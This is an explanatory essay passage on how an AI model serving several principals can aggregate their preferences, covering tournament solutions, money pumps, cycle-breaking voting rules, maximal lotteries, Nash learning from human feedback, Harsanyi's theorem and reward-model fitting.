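Computing time is a minor concern for a household choosing among a few plans. Fast methods exist for finding the top cycle, Copeland set, uncovered set and bipartisan set, even on long menus. Menus of assignments, such as all the ways to divide rooms or chores, are an exception. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) points out that the uncovered set can then be exponentially large, though in many of its simulated cases it contained only two assignments.

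Deciding whether an option belongs to the Banks set is NP-complete, even with only five voters, so no known method is fast on every large menu. Thomas Schwartz proposed the *tournament equilibrium set*, which always lies inside the Banks set, in 1990. *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* (2026) shows that deciding membership in this set is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones.

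Finding a single member of the Banks set is easy, however. The assistant goes down a list of the options and keeps each one that beats everything it has kept so far. The last one it keeps is in the set. But the result depends on the order of the list, since a list that begins a, b gives b and one that begins b, y, x gives x. If an assistant used this shortcut, whoever ordered the list would have much the same power as an agenda setter.

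### Two plans at a time

When the menu has only two plans, all five rules choose the majority winner, so they choose C from A and C, B from C and B, and A from B and A. If the assistant applies any of these rules only to its current booking and the latest offer, the trader can still run the original money pump. Stability does not prevent this, because it restricts what happens when an unchosen plan leaves the menu, and all three holiday plans are in the chosen set.

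Choosing once from the whole menu and keeping to that choice protects the agent, as it did the assistant that recognized the circle, booked A and refused to swap. An assistant that uses a tournament solution can keep its booking as long as the booking is in the set the solution selects, and otherwise swaps once into that set. On a fixed menu, it therefore pays at most one fee. Each plan added to the menu may push the current booking out of the set, in which case the assistant pays at most one more fee.

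The assistant must also keep counting plans after a trader withdraws them. Otherwise the trader could take B off the menu, sell the assistant C in exchange for A, then withdraw A and bring back B. But if every plan in the set has really sold out, the assistant has to choose again from the rest, so a seller who can create such shortages gets another chance to collect a fee.

### Choosing within the set

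In the holiday circle, a tournament solution can't narrow the choice. Each plan beats one of the others and loses to the other, so a rule that treats the plans alike must return all three. Brandt and Harrenstein show that their condition on removing options leads to the same result. If a rule chose only A from the three plans, it would also have to choose A when B was removed, but a majority prefers C to A. If it chose A and B, it would have to keep both when C was removed, but a majority prefers A to B.

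The assistant still has to book something, and two of its principals will object whatever it books. Heitzig's *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* gives a reason to reject their objection. If the assistant books A, a majority can argue for C instead, but equally strong arguments favor B over C and A over B. If the argument for C were enough to exclude A, similar arguments would exclude B and C as well, leaving no options. The argument also doesn't put C in a better position than A. Heitzig suggests that the group then pick an acceptable option at random or let one member decide.

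Principals can gain by lying if they know how the assistant breaks ties. Suppose it breaks them alphabetically and would book A, principal 2's last choice. If principal 2 falsely claims to prefer C to B, then C, their second choice, beats both other plans and is booked. If principal 2 doesn't know how the assistant will break ties, the same lie is risky, because the honest ranking might have led to B, their first choice. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein report that all the rules in the table except Copeland's and perhaps Banks's are *strategyproof* in the limited sense that no principal can be sure of gaining by lying.

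### Dropping the weakest majority

Fischer, Hudry and Niedermeier note in *Weighted tournament solutions* that an obvious next step is to use the size of each majority as well as its direction. Suppose a team of twelve principals shares an assistant. Three rank A over B over C, five rank B over C over A, and four rank C over A over B.

| Comparison | In favor | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
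| A over B | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| B over C | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| C over A | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The majorities still form a circle, but the one for A over B is clearly the weakest. Without it, the order is B over C over A. Several well-known rules put B first:

- *Ranked pairs*, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, takes the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a circle. It accepts C over A, then B over C, and skips A over B.
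- Markus Schulze's rule compares chains of majority wins, and a chain is only as strong as its smallest margin. B reaches A through C with strength 4, while A reaches B with strength 2, so B ranks above A.
- John Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees most often with the principals' own, counting each principal's view of each pair. B over C over A scores 5 + 8 + 9 = 22 agreements out of 36. The runner-up, C over A over B, scores 20.
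- Split Cycle, which Holliday and Pacuit (2020) propose in *Split Cycle*, discards the smallest majority in every circle. The remaining majorities count as defeats, and any option without a defeat is acceptable. B defeats C and C defeats A, so only B is left.

Split Cycle does not rank B above A, because no majority prefers B to A. Its defeats never form a circle, but they need not form a ranking either. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* describes a circle as raising the threshold for defeat without making it infinite. In the team's circle, a margin has to exceed 2 to count as a defeat. A plan outside the circle that loses to all three plans in it by the smallest possible margin is still defeated, because the higher threshold applies only to comparisons within the circle.

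### What a ranking costs the group

A trader cannot pump an assistant that follows a fixed ranking. If the assistant holds A, it will pay to switch to C and then to B, but it will refuse to go back to A. If it books B from the start, it never pays to switch, whatever order the plans are mentioned in.

The assistant must then refuse to switch to A, although seven of the twelve principals want it. It can answer them with a stronger form of Heitzig's argument. If it switched to A, nine principals would ask for C, and then eight would ask for B. Both majorities are larger than the one for A. But the seven can reply that nobody has offered them C, and that between A and B they are in the majority.

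A new option can also reverse the ranking of two existing ones. With only A and B available, A wins by 7 to 5. When C is added, B moves ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind and the assistant doesn't book C. A trader who controls whether C is available could exploit this. The assistant pays to switch from A to B when C appears, and pays to switch back when C disappears. To prevent this, the assistant has to either keep its original ranking of A and B or continue to include C in the ranking after C disappears.

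These reversals violate Brandt and Harrenstein's condition. By their argument about the three-plan circle, any rule that follows the majority on pairs and picks a single plan from a circle must sometimes change its choice when a plan it rejected is removed. A designer therefore has to choose between a consistent rule that leaves a tie and a rule that picks one plan but whose choice can depend on which other plans are available.

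Holliday and Pacuit think some reversals are right, because the large majorities for C over A and B over C are evidence against A that the assistant lacks until C appears. They object only when adding an option that loses to the previous winner makes a third option win. Split Cycle prevents this, but ranked pairs and Schulze's rule do not. Under those two rules, a seller can sometimes displace the leading plan by adding one that most principals like less than the leader.

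They also object to Schulze's use of chains, because A can eliminate D through intermediate options even when no majority prefers A to D. The assistant would have trouble explaining that to D's supporters. Ranked pairs also relies on indirect comparisons, and for some sets of rankings the two rules have no winner in common.

But Split Cycle can leave several options undefeated. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule always choose from these. Simple Stable Voting instead goes through the comparisons "X against Y" from the largest margin down and picks the first X that would win if Y were not on the menu. In *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025) use a computer to prove that if no two margins are equal, this rule always picks an undefeated option from menus of up to six. They also found a menu of seven on which it picks a defeated one.

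Removing the last ties has another drawback. *Positive involvement* is the reasonable requirement that a winning plan should not lose because a new principal joins and ranks it first. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) proves that no rule can satisfy this requirement, always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists, never elect an option that loses every comparison, and also make ties sufficiently rare.

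Like a known tie-breaking method, these rankings give principals a reason to lie. The four principals who rank C over A over B get their last choice, B. If all four report A over C over B instead, A beats both other plans by 7 to 5, and they get their second choice, A.

### Why household size matters

Margins help only when they differ, and in small groups they often can't. Suppose no principal is indifferent between plans. As before, each principal can agree with at most two of the three steps in a three-plan circle, while each step needs a majority. This leaves few possibilities:

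| Principals | Possible support for the three steps | Is one step weakest? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 2, 2 | never |
| 4 | no circle possible | |
| 5 | 3, 3, 3 or 4, 3, 3 | never |
| 6 | 4, 4, 4 | never |
| 7 | 4, 4, 4 or 5, 4, 4 or 6, 4, 4 or 5, 5, 4 | only with 5, 5, 4 |

At most six people can share Google's CC, so if their majority preferences among three plans form a circle, at least two of the majorities tie for weakest. When five people share it and the majorities have 4, 3 and 3 supporters, Split Cycle discards the two majorities of 3. The majority of 4 still rules out one plan, leaving two. In the other circles possible among three, five or six people, all three plans remain.

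For a household, then, a cycle-breaking rule usually adds little to the bipartisan set, which excludes Pareto-dominated plans and does not change when a rejected plan becomes unavailable. For a team of twelve whose majorities clearly differ in size, ranked pairs or Split Cycle can settle on one plan by overruling the smallest majority in the cycle, if the assistant keeps to the result when the available plans change.

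Ranked pairs needs a way to order equal margins. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) describes a proposal by Thomas Zavist and Tideman to use one voter's ranking for this. In the three-person holiday circle, that principal's ranking would become the group's. If the principals want to remain equals, they can instead choose among the tied plans at random.

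## Does choosing by lottery protect the agent?

A draw at equal odds suits the three-person holiday circle, where every plan wins once and loses once by the same margin. The team of twelve needs different odds, because A leads B by 2 votes, B leads C by 4 and C leads A by 6. If each plan had a one-third chance, B and C would each lead the drawn plan by two thirds of a vote on average. A *maximal lottery* sets the odds so that no plan leads the drawn plan on average.

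### Setting the odds

Imagine two players who each name a plan without seeing the other's choice. The player whose plan has more support among the principals wins the margin from the other, so naming C against A wins 6. A player who always names the same plan is easy to beat, as in rock-paper-scissors. The safest strategy is to mix the plans at random, and a maximal lottery is a mix with the best possible worst case. If M(x, y) is the margin of x over y, and a lottery p gives x the probability pₓ, the expected margin of p over another lottery q is

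Σ pₓ M(x, y) q_y, summed over all x and y

A maximal lottery is a p that makes the lowest value of this sum, over all possible q, as high as it can be.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a lottery exists and never loses on average. By the theorem, there is a number v such that one player can secure an average margin of at least v and the other can keep that average from exceeding v. Both players have the same plans to choose from, and M(y, x) = −M(x, y), so each can secure whatever the other can. They can't both secure a positive average, because one player's gain is the other's loss. So v is zero, and some lottery has an expected margin of at least zero against every plan and every other lottery.

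For the team of twelve, let a, b and c be the probabilities of plans A, B and C. The lottery must not lose to any plan:

- Against A: −2b + 6c ≥ 0, so b is at most 3c.
- Against B: 2a − 4c ≥ 0, so a is at least 2c.
- Against C: −6a + 4b ≥ 0, so b is at least 1.5a, and therefore at least 3c.

These conditions force b = 3c and a = 2c. Since the probabilities add up to 1, A gets 1/3, B gets 1/2 and C gets 1/6.

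| Opposing plan | When A is drawn (1/3) | When B is drawn (1/2) | When C is drawn (1/6) | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 × 1/2 = −1 | +6 × 1/6 = +1 | 0 |
| B | +2 × 1/3 = +2/3 | 0 | −4 × 1/6 = −2/3 | 0 |
| C | −6 × 1/3 = −2 | +4 × 1/2 = +2 | 0 | 0 |

In a three-plan circle, each plan's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. The results can look odd in a small household. Suppose four of five people prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, and three prefer C to A. The lottery then gives C a chance of 3/5 and A and B 1/5 each, so it can still pick B even though four of the five prefer A.

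A maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. If the number of principals is odd and their rankings have no ties, there is exactly one maximal lottery. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find a maximal lottery quickly even for long menus.

### Merging groups and copying plans

Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed them in 1984. One of their attractions is *population-consistency*, which means that if two groups accept the same lottery, the merged group should accept it too. Suppose two families that use maximal lotteries decide to travel together. The merged group's margins are the sums of the two families' margins, so a lottery that loses to no other lottery in either family also loses to none in the merged group.

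*Composition-consistency* concerns options so similar that every principal ranks them next to each other. Adding such a variant should not affect the other options' chances, and the variants should divide their joint chance as they would if they were the only options. If the seller of plan A lists it a second time at a higher price, the two listings together still have a 1/3 chance, and the cheaper one gets all of it. When the assistant picked at random from the Copeland set, the second listing raised A's chance from 1/3 to 1/2. But the protection holds only if every principal ranks the variants together, and Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-copy can shift the odds however close it is.

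Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that, under mild conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule with both properties. They present this as one possible resolution of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, since population-consistency is characteristic of Borda's rule and maximal lotteries also select a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. The original proof describes a population by the share of voters who hold each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend the result to groups with a specific number of voters. They also show that a rule that doesn't use randomness cannot both be population-consistent and leave the other options' chances unchanged when someone adds a variant of one option.

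These are good reasons to choose these odds if an assistant uses a lottery at all. But they concern merged groups and copied options, and don't cover what happens when somebody asks to change the result.

### Training a language model towards the lottery

Instead of giving each response a single score, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that can represent circles. It takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy π, meaning the probabilities with which the language model gives each response, that does best against its strongest opponent:

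π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. It equals one half plus half the expected margin, with margins measured as shares. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, the solution is therefore a maximal lottery. It is also a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

In practice, training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point μ. The objective becomes

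P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when two policies are identical and grows as they differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of response on which the preference model is most reliable. It also guarantees a single equilibrium, but one that is generally no longer a maximal lottery. Suppose responses A, B and C form a circle of two-thirds majorities, and the starting model gives A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each. With τ = 0.1, the trained model would give A about 63 per cent of the time, C 30 per cent and B 7 per cent, although the maximal lottery gives each one third. The developer's starting model thus influences which response users see most often, even when the group's preferences are evenly balanced.

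Nash-MD, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues, trains a model by comparing its responses with those from a blend of its current version and the starting model, and rewarding it for responses that the preference model scores higher. If the calculations are exact, the model's KL divergence from the equilibrium after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). In a test on summarising text, another language model judged the best Nash-MD version better than a conventionally trained model in about 60 per cent of comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution that this comparison was not fair because the two methods used different learned models of preference.

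Halpern and colleagues report a bound on how much welfare Nash learning can lose. Suppose each response gives each person a utility u between 0 and 1, and the person prefers y to y′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−η(u(y) − u(y′))))

The larger η is, the more reliably people choose the response with the higher utility. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility its own policy achieves. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang's *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that, for large η, Nash learning has a distortion of at most about η/2, and that no method given one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee less. It also finds that conventional training has a distortion of at least about η without the penalty, and can have exponentially large or even unlimited distortion with it. Nash learning keeps its guarantee when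 compared with policies that stay equally close to the starting model. Still, with η = 20 the best policy could achieve about ten times the average utility of the one Nash learning finds, because comparisons show which response people prefer but very little about how strongly they prefer it.

### What recent tests measured

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested a related method called Direct Nash Optimization. After three rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o, adjusted for answer length, rose from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent. Part of this gain may reflect a bias towards GPT-4o's style, because GPT-4o also wrote the example answers, rated the training data and judged which answers won.

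Tsai and colleagues also note that they did not test how the method handles circular (intransitive) preferences. Its practical version would have trouble representing them, because the annotator gives each response a score from 0 to 6. The theoretical guarantee applies to an even mixture of the models from every round, but the researchers did not evaluate that mixture.

Another criticism is that the lottery can produce too little variety. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, consider a model that offers several responses and lets the user pick one. If 51 per cent of users prefer X and 49 per cent prefer Y, Nash learning without a penalty always produces X, so a second sample adds nothing. Cai and Zheng propose training the model in a game with more players, where it has to beat several rivals' responses at once. With k samples, the resulting model can satisfy the user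 at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any single rival response, or at least two thirds of the time with two samples. A shared assistant that shows its principals a shortlist may therefore need a different lottery from one that books a plan outright.

### Why the draw has to bind

Suppose the team of twelve holds its draw and B wins. Seven of the twelve prefer A to B. If the assistant lets them reopen the choice, a trader can charge the assistant for moving from B to A, from A to C and from C back to B, just as if there had been no draw.

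A maximal lottery is guaranteed not to lose on average only against opponents who choose before seeing the draw. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) studies a game in which the second player sees the first player's actual choice. The first player then gains nothing by randomising, because the second can always answer A with C, C with B and B with A, which is the trader's route around the circle. Pásztor and colleagues use this route to help people: a user who rejects two drafts will have seen all three possibilities, while three independent draws at equal odds would include their favorite only 70 per cent of the time. Unlike a user rejecting drafts, someone who rebooks a holiday usually has to pay a fee.

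Refusing to swap named plans isn't enough to protect the agent, since a trader could still sell it a new draw, or sell it a guaranteed plan before the draw. In the three-person circle, each principal values their top plan at 10 and their last plan at 0. The value they give their middle plan determines whether a majority prefers the draw to a guaranteed plan.

| Value of the middle plan | Value of an equal draw to each principal | Before the draw | After the draw |
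|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.33 | Two of three prefer any named plan to the draw | Two of three want to keep the result |
| 5 | 5 | One for each, one indifferent | One for each, one indifferent |
| 4 | 4.67 | Two of three prefer the draw to any named plan | Two of three want to draw again |

If the middle plan is worth 4, a trader could sell the group one redraw after another for up to 0.67 per principal each time, whichever plan was drawn. If it is worth 6, two principals would pay to replace the draw with plan A, and a different pair would pay to replace it with C. The expected margin can still be zero in both cases, because it averages the votes between individual plans, while a vote on the lottery as a whole also depends on how strongly the principals prefer one plan to another.

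An agent that ranks lotteries by expected margin can also have circular preferences. A lottery that gives one plan a probability of 1 is equivalent to that plan, so the original circle reappears at once. It can also appear among lotteries that leave every plan a chance. For the team of twelve, start with the maximal lottery and move halfway towards certainty for one plan:

| Lottery | A | B | C |
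|---|---|---|---|
| Towards A | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Towards B | 1/6 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| Towards C | 1/6 | 1/4 | 7/12 |

The lottery towards A beats the one towards B by an expected margin of 0.5. The one towards B beats the one towards C by 1, and the one towards C beats the one towards A by 1.5. A trader could charge the agent for exchanging these lotteries before the draw. Nothing beats the maximal lottery, but here everything ties with it, so the agent must also refuse to exchange it for anything that only ties.

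The assistant also has to fix the menu before the draw. Removing a plan that has no chance of being drawn does no harm, because a lottery that was unbeaten on the longer menu is still unbeaten on the shorter one, but removing a plan with even a small chance can change the odds a lot. If C, which had only a 1 in 6 chance, is removed from the team's menu, A's chance rises from 1/3 to certainty because A beats B by 7 to 5. The seller of A would therefore have good reason to pay the seller of C to withdraw.

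For a draw to be binding, the principals must agree on the procedure in advance, and the assistant must record the menu and the odds, draw once and keep the result. The principals should also be able to check the draw, because someone who wanted plan C and could secretly discard other results would get it within ten draws about 84 per cent of the time.

Nash learning does not provide this protection, because a language model trained this way normally draws a new response each time someone asks. A principal who dislikes the proposed plan can ask again. To prevent this, the software around the model would have to store the first result and return it to everyone.

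### Who gains from the odds

In the three-person circle, an equal draw gives everyone the same chance of their favorite, and no one person breaks the tie. A maximal lottery is less even-handed when one side has a majority. If three members of a family of five always want the beach and two always want the mountains, the family will go to the beach every year.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to this and propose that an option's chance should be roughly in line with the share of people who rank it first. *Random dictatorship*, which picks one principal at random and follows their ranking, does this exactly. It would send the family to the mountains two years in five on average. Kim and colleagues show that a training method cannot reproduce it from pairwise comparisons alone, but an assistant that has everyone's full ranking can. With values of 10, 6 and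 0, the two lotteries treat the team of twelve quite differently:

| Principals | Expected value under the maximal lottery | Expected value under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 3 who rank A over B over C | 6.33 | 5.00 |
| 5 who rank B over C over A | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| 4 who rank C over A over B | 3.67 | 4.83 |

The smallest group does best under the maximal lottery, while the four who want C do much worse than everyone else. Those four can get 6 for certain by reporting the same false ranking that helped them under ranked pairs, A over C over B. Random dictatorship removes the incentive to lie, but it never chooses a plan D that is everyone's second choice, even if they all like it almost as much as their favorite.

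Maximal lotteries can also respond strangely when someone changes their ranking. If one of the five who rank B over C over A moves A to the top, all three plans end up with a chance of 1/3. A's chance stays the same, while C's doubles even though this person moved it from second place to last.

The odds also depend on whose preferences the lottery combines. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed votes from LMArena, a website where people compare AI models' answers. The maximal lottery for all users gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all the probability, although the model did noticeably worse among speakers of some languages. A lottery designed to help whichever language group fared worst divided the probability among four models. An assistant for a large organisation could protect individual departments in the same way, if the principals agreed on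 which groups to count.

### When chance is a poor way to choose

A lottery based only on rankings can leave everyone worse off than a plan chosen outright. Suppose the holiday assistant finds a plan D that each of the three principals ranks third, just below their middle plan, and values at 5.8. D loses to each of A, B and C by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery gives it no chance. But before the draw, all three would prefer D to the lottery, which is worth an average of 5.33 to each of them. The assistant can't detect this without asking how much they like each plan.

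Bad luck is easier to accept when the lottery is repeated. In an annual holiday draw among three options at equal odds, a principal has only a 1 in 27 chance of getting their last choice three years running. But three siblings who ask an assistant what to do with their late parents' house would draw only once, and no later draw could make up for a loss. The assistant could show the loser that the odds were fair, but not that the result was a good one.

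Pásztor and colleagues point out that randomness is also undesirable where people need consistent answers. Two patients with the same condition should not get different advice because a model drew different responses.

A lottery that everyone accepted beforehand is a reasonable way to choose a holiday or a restaurant. When a choice is grave and irreversible, the assistant should return it to the people it serves unless they have explicitly agreed to leave it to chance.

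## Does adding up scores or utilities remove the problem?

The maximal lottery gave plan D no chance, although all three holiday principals preferred D to the draw. An assistant that asks how much each principal values each plan can find D by adding up the answers. D totals 3 × 5.8 = 17.4, while A, B and C each total 10 + 6 + 0 = 16.

If D sells out, the assistant treats the other three plans as equally good and refuses any swap that carries a fee. For example, moving from A to C for a fee of 1 per principal would lower the total from 16 to 13.

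### Why totals cannot form a circle

Let S(X) be the total value of plan X, and suppose the assistant pays a total fee of f for a swap only if the new plan's total exceeds the old one's by more than f. The gains from one lap around the circle are

[S(C) − S(A)] + [S(B) − S(C)] + [S(A) − S(B)] = 0

Each of the three gains would have to exceed f, which is impossible if they add up to zero. The same holds for a circle of any length. The upfront money pump fails too, because A totals 13 once it has been paid for, while every plan the later votes could lead to totals 16.

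Agenda setters also lose most of their power, because the plan with the highest total wins whatever order the assistant compares them in. In the meeting-place example, the principals travel 6.0 km in total to the centre and 7.5 km to the setter's first proposal, so the assistant rejects that proposal. It also rejects the first step of the scheme that left a setter with $897 of the travel budget, because that step cuts the principals' total from $900 to $602. The order can still matter when totals are equal, as with A, B and C.

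### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that a weighted sum is the only acceptable choice under two assumptions. The first is that the agent and all its principals rank lotteries by expected utility. The second is *Pareto indifference*, which means that if every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent. The agent's utility for any option x must then have the form

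U(x) = c + w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

where uᵢ is principal i's utility, wᵢ is a fixed weight and c is a constant. Pareto indifference alone allows zero or even negative weights. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds a *strong Pareto* condition, under which the agent must prefer one lottery to another if at least one principal does and nobody prefers the reverse. Positive weights are then always possible. The theorem also takes the probabilities as agreed, unlike the cases of conflicting beliefs discussed earlier.

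Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), and later writers supplied several other proofs. One uses a table with a row of utilities for each principal and a column for each option. Take two lotteries and let d(x) be the difference between the probabilities they give to option x. These differences add up to zero. Principal i is indifferent between the lotteries when the sum of uᵢ(x)d(x) is zero. If every principal is indifferent, the agent must be too, so the sum of U(x)d(x) must also be zero, where U is the agent's utility. By a standard result in linear algebra, this holds for all such differences only if the agent's row is a weighted sum of the principals' rows plus a constant.

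The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts for everybody. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want on reflection. The post warns that an AI that combines people's preferences in any way other than a weighted sum of their utilities may choose something worse for everyone.

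### Whose units and whose weights?

Adding utilities requires a common unit, which expected-utility theory does not provide. Principal 3's choices among lotteries fit the values 20, 12 and 0 just as well as 10, 6 and 0. With the larger numbers, C totals 26, A 22 and B 16, so the choice of unit determines which plan the assistant books.

Many economists therefore reject comparisons of utility between people. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, partly by using Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. Counting these increments would measure everyone's happiness in the same unit, but an assistant has no obvious way to observe them.

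A simpler solution is to rescale everyone's values so that their best plan scores 10 and their worst 0. The assistant must do this only once, for a fixed list of plans. If it rescales for every new menu, each principal will score any two-plan menu as 10 for one plan and 0 for the other. Adding these scores amounts to counting votes, so the original money pump works again.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights either. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) note that setting the weights concentrates power in whoever sets them, and that AI developers already do this implicitly by choosing whose comparisons to train on. They also estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Maximising the sum left some of these people worse off than random answers would have.

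A designer can prevent this by guaranteeing everyone a minimum. The best result still maximizes a weighted sum, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. But the extra weights depend on which outcomes are achievable. If the assistant recalculated them whenever a plan appeared or sold out, its ranking of two other plans could change, and a trader could exploit the reversals.

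### Fairness and the product of utilities

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that a sum doesn't reflect how fairly the agent chooses. Suppose two principals want the last seat on a flight, and the seat is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The total is 1 whether the agent gives the seat to principal 1 or tosses a coin, but the toss seems better because it gives principal 2 a chance.

An agent that agrees with Diamond may be open to exploitation. If principal 1 wins the toss, principal 1 is again certain to get the seat. The agent considers this worse than a toss, so it would pay for another toss. To avoid this, it has to treat a seat won in a fair toss as a different outcome from a seat it assigned directly.

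A related proposal is to multiply the principals' utilities, which favors equal outcomes. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. The sums are equal, but the first response has the higher product. Multiplying also removes the need for a common unit, since doubling one person's values doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it requires a meaningful zero, such as the value of staying at home.

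Ranking known outcomes by the product of the principals' utilities can't produce a circle, because each outcome gets a single number. Problems arise when the options include lotteries. Suppose plan X is worth 10 to principal 1 and 1 to principal 2, plan Y is worth 1 and 10 respectively, and plan Z is worth 4 to both. The assistant holds Z and evaluates a lottery by multiplying the principals' expected utilities.

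| Step | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold Z | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Pay 0.5 each for an equal draw between X and Y | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| The draw picks X | 9.5 | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| Pay another 0.5 each to return to Z | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The assistant accepts both trades and ends up with Z, with each principal 1 poorer. If it averaged the products of the possible outcomes instead, the draw would score 10 even without a fee. The assistant would then keep Z, although both principals prefer the draw. Harsanyi's theorem implies that no way of multiplying avoids both problems. The assistant can still protect itself by treating the draw as binding.

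### Reward models and Borda scores

When developers use people's comparisons to fit a score r(y) to each response y, they call the result a *reward model*. They typically use the *Bradley–Terry* formula, which sets the probability that a person prefers y to z at

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Halpern and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, these scores rank responses by their Borda scores. The conditions are that the developer knows the exact share of people who prefer each response to every other, and that the model can give every response its own score.

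Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and D(z) the probability that z comes up as the response for comparison. The fitting procedure minimises

−Σ D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all y and z

At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

Σ D(z) P(y ≻ z) = Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all z

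The left side is how often y wins against a randomly drawn response, which is its Borda score expressed as a share. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response y. One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer response A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons on average, so the reward model gives all three the same score. It then predicts an even split on every pair, as it would if everyone were indifferent among the three, even though people actually split two to one on each pair.

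The fitted scores are also not the sums of utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that barely cares from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under some assumptions about how preferences vary.

Real reward models use shared parameters to score responses they have never seen, so they can violate even unanimity, which the Borda rule satisfies. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that a model whose score is a weighted sum of a response's features can rank y above z even when every annotator prefers z. The same weights apply to every comparison, so the weights that fit best overall may get a unanimous comparison wrong. An agent guided by such scores might pay for a swap that all its principals oppose.

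### Who supplies the options?

In the team of twelve, a seller can exploit Borda scores by adding another plan. Three members rank A over B over C, five rank B over C over A, and four rank C over A over B, so B and C tie at 13 points. If the seller adds a plan D that everyone ranks just below C, all twelve members give C an extra point, but only the eight who rank B above D give B one. C then leads B by 25 to 21.

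Any of the three sellers can win by adding such decoys:

| Plan | Original menu | One decoy just below C | One decoy just below B | Two decoys just below A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 | 17 | 34 |
| B | 13 | 21 | 25 | 23 |
| C | 13 | 25 | 17 | 31 |

A trader who controls the menu can run a money pump this way. When the team has booked B, the trader lists D and sells the team a swap to C. The trader then replaces D with a decoy ranked just below B and sells the team a swap back to B. Deleting Pareto-dominated plans would remove D, but the trader could prevent that by making D slightly better for one member. If that member ranks D just above C, D stays on the menu and C still beats B by 24 to 21.

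In training, whoever supplies the responses for comparison has the same power. Suppose responses A, B and C form the two-thirds circle, and B makes up half of the comparison pool while A and C make up a quarter each. If a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win, A wins 54 per cent of the time, B 50 per cent and C 46 per cent. A gets the highest reward because it beats B and B comes up most often. A developer who wanted C to win could simply add more copies of A, which C beats.

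This can happen by accident, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward fitting is sensitive to near-copies. They propose weighting each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other candidate. A near-copy then takes most of its weight from the original. If people's preferences change only gradually between similar responses, adding a close enough copy barely changes any score.

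Procaccia and colleagues tested standard and weighted fitting on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward at first, but those about art overtook them when the researchers added near-copies. With weighted fitting, the scores changed little. The researchers designed the test to expose the problem, and it doesn't show how common near-copies are in real training data. Halpern and colleagues add that a designer still has to decide which responses count as close.

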